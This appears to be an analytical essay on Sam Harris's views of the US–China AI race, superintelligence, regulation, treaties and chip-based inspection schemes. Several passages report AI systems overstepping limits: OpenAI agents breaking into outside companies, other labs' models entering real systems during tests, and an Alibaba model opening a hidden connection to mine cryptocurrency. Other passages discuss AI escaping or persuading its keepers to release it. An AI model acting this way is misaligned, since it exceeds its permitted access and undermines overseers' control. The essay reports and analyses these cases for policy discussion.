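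Harris has made the first of these points himself. In December 2025 he asked what America would do if it learned that China had a perfect, obedient superintelligence. He put the chance that America would "just bomb them" at 50-50. He also imagined China using nuclear weapons if America had the superintelligence. If he is right, a clear American victory could start a war, even though winning was supposed to prevent one.

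Harris's best reply is that all this gives both countries a reason to stop, but America would still have to decide what to do if China refused. But Katzke and Futerman argue that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it can trust the other to do the same. Harris's claim that China is "guaranteed to attempt" to build AI weapons doesn't settle whether China would hold back on those terms, because he was describing what it would do if America were racing too.

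### Whether China is in the same race

China may not be trying to build superintelligence as fast as it can. Scharre thinks the two countries are competing mainly to adopt AI, and Chinese policy partly supports this view. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents across the economy by 2027. Tristan Harris adds that the Communist Party will not let AI get out of control, because its first priority is to stay in control. If China is not already racing to build superintelligence, an American push to get there first could cause it to start.

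But Chinese companies have their own ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal. A government that cares mostly about adoption might also change its mind if it saw the United States getting close to superintelligence. Harris's worry about drones does not depend on superintelligence, since a country can build very dangerous weapons with much less advanced AI. The evidence about China's goals therefore weakens the case for a race to superintelligence more than the case for military deterrence.

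### What a three-month lead could buy

The size of the American lead depends on how one measures it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models on public sale. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months for open-weight models. Neither figure includes the stronger models that labs have not released, which matter most if a single step to superintelligence decides the race.

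America has a much bigger lead in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though this compares two sites rather than the two countries. Distillation can copy a model's abilities, but it doesn't provide computing power, so the computing gap may be the better guide to who can run the most experiments, or the most AI workers, in a year or two.

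In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the safety rules under discussion would slow American labs very little. If audits and safety reports slowed a lab by 2%, it would lose about a week a year and take twelve years to use up a three-month lead. This is a strong answer to anyone who opposes audits because of China, but it doesn't address Sam Harris's question about becoming slow and careful, because solving the alignment problem might take years of work rather than an extra week.

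A cautious leader could also use a short lead for defence, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A six-month lead in cybersecurity leaves time to repair a lot of important software. Even a three-month lead would leave room for a pause like OpenAI's eleven days in the autumn, which would use about an eighth of it. But each pause shortens the lead, perhaps permanently, and the lead could vanish overnight if someone stole the model.

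The writer Gwern Branwen asks what the winner of the race is supposed to do next. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. To turn a few months' lead in AI into lasting safety, the United States would have to either stop China from catching up, by sabotage, threats or force, or get an agreement while it was ahead. Harris prefers an agreement, but in the Big Think interview he did not explain how winning would lead to one.

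An American lab can use the country's lead over China to be more cautious only if its American rivals slow down too. If Anthropic stopped for three months to work on safety, OpenAI and Google could overtake it long before a Chinese lab did. The American labs could all slow down without China's consent, but by Raschka's measure they would have about three months before the best Chinese model caught up with the ones they now sell.

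## What Harris wants from regulation and international agreement

Harris would rather end the race by agreement than win it, but he has always explained the danger more fully than the remedy. In the printed version of his TED talk, *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us* (Harris, 2016), he admitted, "I don't have a solution to this problem". He asked more people to think about it and proposed "something like a Manhattan Project" to work out how to avoid an arms race and align superintelligence. The project would not build superintelligence itself, because he thought others would inevitably do that.

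The Manhattan Project is an odd model for avoiding an arms race, since it was one government's secret effort to get a bomb before Germany did, and its success started the nuclear arms race. Harris presumably had its scale and urgency in mind. Three months after the talk, Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that supports best practices. An article from York University in Toronto asked whether this was the answer Harris had hoped for, but it was much less. In April 2026 Tristan Harris put the previous year's funding for AI safety research organisations at $133 million. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, more than 200 times as much.

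More money might not be enough to solve alignment, which is half of what Harris proposed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years working on it. Two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, told Harris in *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), an episode of *Making Sense*, that alignment research was moving too slowly to catch up with AI, so MIRI had turned to warning the public. A far bigger effort might do better. But if they are right that alignment research can't keep up, it can succeed only if the other half of Harris's proposal, avoiding an arms race, succeeds first.

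### From no brake to a stop button

In 2016 Harris wrote that the train had left the station and "there's no brake to pull". By December 2025 he wanted a stop button for AI. In the episode that StationLM transcribed, he said that a morally sane and competent government would be forcing "some sort of global approach to this global problem". He was not calling for an end to AI development, which he thought no government would accept. These remarks suggest that he wants the ability to halt AI if it becomes too dangerous, which is close to what the lab employees asked Washington for seven months later.

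Harris wanted to pair his economic threat to China with a "carrot", the chance to solve global problems together. He blamed Donald Trump more than anyone else for making this impossible, and said a Kamala Harris administration would have kept working with allies. It probably would have, but getting China to cooperate is harder than getting democracies to. Joe Biden also valued alliances, but his main result with Xi Jinping on AI was a short statement about nuclear weapons.

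### Rules at home

Harris has given a lot of time to guests who want binding rules. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (episode 379, August 12, 2024), he spoke with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing of the largest models. Both guests supported the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the next month. It had divided Silicon Valley, according to KQED's *Can California Still Lead on AI Regulation Following Newsom's Veto*. Inviting two supporters suggests that Harris was sympathetic, but it doesn't show that he endorsed their proposals. Government regulation was also among the topics of *Countdown to Superintelligence*, his June 2025 conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

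Yudkowsky and Soares go further than any of these guests and argue for a worldwide halt. In the opening half-hour of their episode, Harris talked about careless companies rather than treaties. He recalled Yudkowsky's old thought experiments, in which a lab keeps a powerful AI sealed off and agonises over whether to let it out. In reality, Harris said, anything "plausibly useful" goes straight to millions of people. Yudkowsky replied that he had made his argument hold even for careful companies, because a clever enough AI could persuade its keepers to release it.

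The two complaints call for different laws. If the problem is that companies release systems too soon, a government can require tests before a product goes on sale. If a system can do harm while it is still in the lab, the rules have to cover what companies build and how they train it.

Harris said more in his own voice in April 2026. He said that, on the American side at least, nothing would "force anyone to do anything", and later asked Tristan Harris whether it was true that there was "basically no regulation". The phrase "basically no regulation" was a little too strong, because Newsom had signed SB 53 in September 2025. Wiener wrote that bill after the veto, and the *Scaling Laws* podcast from Lawfare discusses it as a successor to the failed one. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But it doesn't let California delay a model, so Harris's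 earlier remark that nothing would force anyone to act was nearly right.

Sam Harris blamed a "dogma" that any top-down control is a step towards an Orwellian state. He found it understandable but "quite obviously dysfunctional", and Tristan Harris added that America regulates aeroplanes, drugs and sandwiches. A better version of the worry is that a regulator that could stop superintelligence would have to see inside private data centres and forbid work that had not yet hurt anyone. A president could turn that power against a company he disliked. Since Sam Harris thinks the current government is kleptocratic, he has more reason than most people to want published rules and courts that can enforce them.

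Harris also said that Sam Altman had been asking for years to be regulated, and that this was "maybe" honest. Altman did ask the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. A preference for federal rules explains the opposition to SB 1047 but not the 2025 testimony. Altman may have changed his mind, but a general request for regulation commits him to little until there is a specific bill.

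### Waiting for a Chernobyl

In the same conversation, Sam Harris said that "a Chernobyl-scale event might be the best-case scenario at this point". He found it hard to imagine anything less than terror solving the coordination problem, and pictured China and America coming to the table "with ashen faces". Tristan Harris had brought up Chernobyl as the kind of disaster to avoid by acting on foresight.

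The real Chernobyl disaster did lead to international agreements. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. By the end of September, governments had adopted one convention on reporting nuclear accidents and another on helping with them, but they didn't adopt one on reactor safety until 1994. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000.

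Other shocks have accelerated an arms race. Hiroshima was a frightening demonstration of a new technology, and within two weeks Stalin had set up a special committee to speed up work on the Soviet bomb. An American plan for international control of atomic energy failed at the United Nations the following year. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led within a year to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, but it also encouraged the Soviet Union to build many more missiles.

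The difference may be what leaders learn from the shock. They saw from Chernobyl that a technology could harm the country that owned it, and from Hiroshima that it could give that country an advantage. An AI that escaped from its developer and wrecked the developer's own country might make everyone hold back. If an AI crippled another country's power grid, and nobody could tell whether it had gone out of control or followed orders, generals would probably want one like it.

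Harris's own premises also create a timing problem. He thinks people will probably get only one chance with a superintelligence, and that it might arrive in a single step. A useful accident would have to involve an AI strong enough to terrify two governments but weak enough for people to survive it and switch it off. There may be a period of years when such an accident could happen if AI's abilities grow gradually, but if they jump, there may be no such period, and people would not survive the first Chernobyl.

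Smaller accidents have already had some effect. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered real systems during tests. Nobody died, but OpenAI paused some of its work, and Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Harris had expected less, predicting in April that people who dismiss the danger would treat each incident as a solved problem and go on playing "whack-a-mole".

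Sam Harris also agreed with an example that counts against his claim about terror, in which a film frightened a president without anyone having to die. *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, drew about 100 million American viewers in November 1983, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Sam Harris remembered watching it and said it had worried Reagan. Tristan Harris credits the film with helping to bring about Reagan's 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik. That is a lot to claim for a film shown three years earlier, before Gorbachev was in power.

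### A hotline, a ban and liability

When Sam Harris asked what could be done soon, Tristan Harris made the specific proposals. He wanted a hotline, like the nuclear one, for the leaders of the United States and China to share evidence of dangerous AI behaviour. His example was a model in training at the Chinese company Alibaba that had opened a hidden connection to the outside world and begun mining cryptocurrency. He said the security team found this by accident. He thinks that if leaders and investors all knew about such cases, they would change course even without a treaty.

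Sam Harris guessed that a "minuscule" share of world leaders knew about the Alibaba incident, but he doubted that knowing would be enough, because people often laugh at such stories. Even if he is right, a hotline for reporting such incidents is worth having, because it would cost almost nothing and require little trust. It would matter most for incidents that a lab or an army would otherwise hide, but governments would also be most reluctant to report those.

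Tristan Harris's second proposal was to outlaw "closed-loop recursive self-improvement", in which someone presses a button and an AI runs experiments and rewrites itself repeatedly. He wants prison sentences for anyone who does it. The ban targets the process Sam Harris has feared since 2016, but it is hard to define. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. If that share reaches 99% and one tired engineer approves the results, the process is still technically not closed-loop. A workable ban would have to specify how much a human must understand before approving a change.

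He also wants the law to treat AI as a product, so that companies owe users a duty of care and pay for harm they could have foreseen. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI in a case over a teenager's suicide. The judge declined, at that stage, to accept the company's argument that its chatbot's words were protected speech. Liability needs no agreement with China, but a company can't pay out more than it has, and Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Liability also couldn't compensate anyone after the kind of catastrophe Harris fears most, which would leave no survivors.

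In The Singju Post's transcript, Sam Harris neither objected to any of these proposals nor endorsed them individually. He moved on to chatbots and delusion, and then to the lack of regulation. His own suggestion was "some meeting of the principals". He was clearest that enemies can cooperate on survival. When Tristan Harris listed reasons for America and China to distrust each other, Sam Harris answered that they still needed "a carve out for the end of the world".

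Tristan Harris offered several precedents for such a carve-out, and got some of the history wrong. He said India and Pakistan agreed to share the Indus river system during a shooting war, but they signed the Indus Waters Treaty in peacetime, in September 1960, after years of World Bank mediation. The treaty then survived three wars, which is arguably more impressive, but India suspended it in April 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. Both countries can also measure how much water is in a river, an advantage that an AI agreement would lack.

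Harris's most relevant example is the agreement between Biden and Xi about AI and nuclear weapons, which they reached in Lima in November 2024, not in San Francisco as he remembered. The two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. The agreement included no inspections or penalties. It shows that the two countries can name a shared danger, but it did not require either to give up anything it wanted.

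To show how little the two countries can trust each other, he also said that China hacked the US government's personnel office the day after Xi and Barack Obama had agreed that their countries would not hack each other. But that breach became public in June 2015, and the agreement, which covered only the theft of commercial secrets, came in September. Such theft seems to have declined for a while, before American officials accused China of starting again. The 2015 agreement is a better guide to what an AI agreement might be like than his story or the Lima statement, because it required a real sacrifice and was partly kept.

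### What governments did in 2026

By the summer, Sam Harris's remark that nothing would force an American lab to do anything was out of date. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. In October Lawfare published an analysis titled *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework.

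This is top-down control, but its secrecy should worry Harris. Companies can't plan for rules they don't know, and rival governments can't check whether the rules restrain anyone.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would put such powers into law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which Altman had called disastrous. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what the two Harrises discussed. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, put government evaluators inside the companies, and let the government limit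 how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, about the same as the time between Harris's Big Think interview and the debate over the bill.

Since August 2 the European Commission has had binding powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The planned investigations may test how far these powers reach. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers the tests in which the AI agents escaped. If so, the Commission can't use these powers on the unreleased models that Yudkowsky worries about.

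There has been less progress between America and China. In April Tristan Harris hoped to get uncontrollable AI onto the agenda when Trump and Xi met in mid-May, though he thought the chances were "not good". On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling for the most basic agreement, that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The disclosure would resemble Tristan Harris's hotline, but with more countries taking part. Burnham has also indicated that a British AI law should wait for international principles, so Britain has not yet imposed such rules on its own companies.

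The most encouraging sign came in November, when *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is not a negotiating position and commits China to nothing, but it weakens Sam Harris's claim that only a catastrophe could get the United States and China to take the danger seriously.

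### Catching a cheat

Even if both governments were frightened, each would need to know that the other had really slowed down. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a true superintelligence would probably give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. A government that believes this has a strong motive to cheat and will suspect that its rival does too. Cold War governments could count missile silos by satellite, but in satellite images a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one streaming films.

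Kokotajlo and his colleagues test proposals in this area by writing them out as stories to find where they fail, a method he calls "scenario scrutiny". He told Lawfare that they do this because many ambitious plans "fall apart if you look at them too closely". Their "AI 2040: Plan A" is a scenario in which governments take their advice and delay superintelligence.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a scheme that is a good candidate for such scrutiny. Under this scheme, software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model the chip is training, and the developer keeps records of every large training run. Inspectors later pick chips at random, retrieve the snapshots, and check that the recorded training runs would produce those models. Governments also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build a secret stock.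 The developer doesn't have to publish its models or data.

Random checks can detect cheating by examining only a small share of a country's chips. Suppose a country secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors examine 300 chips at random. The chance that they miss every chip used in the run is 0.99^300, or about 5%, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

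Inspection becomes less reliable when chips are missing from the register. Smugglers have already got Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, and China makes its own, so Chinese factories would have to install the software and admit foreign inspectors. Better algorithms would weaken inspection more slowly. If researchers learn to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a cheat needs 0.1% of the chips instead of 1%, and inspectors have to examine about 3,000 chips to have the same chance of catching it. An agreement would need to tighten its limits as algorithms improved, or restrict the research too.

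Detecting violations is also useless unless they have consequences. Harris's alliance of democracies could help, since the threat of losing its export markets would give China a reason to comply. China would want comparable leverage over America, but Harris doesn't discuss this. Inspections would also have to be frequent. If a two-month lead is enough to dominate the world, as Harris thinks possible, inspectors who visit every three months could arrive after the race is over.
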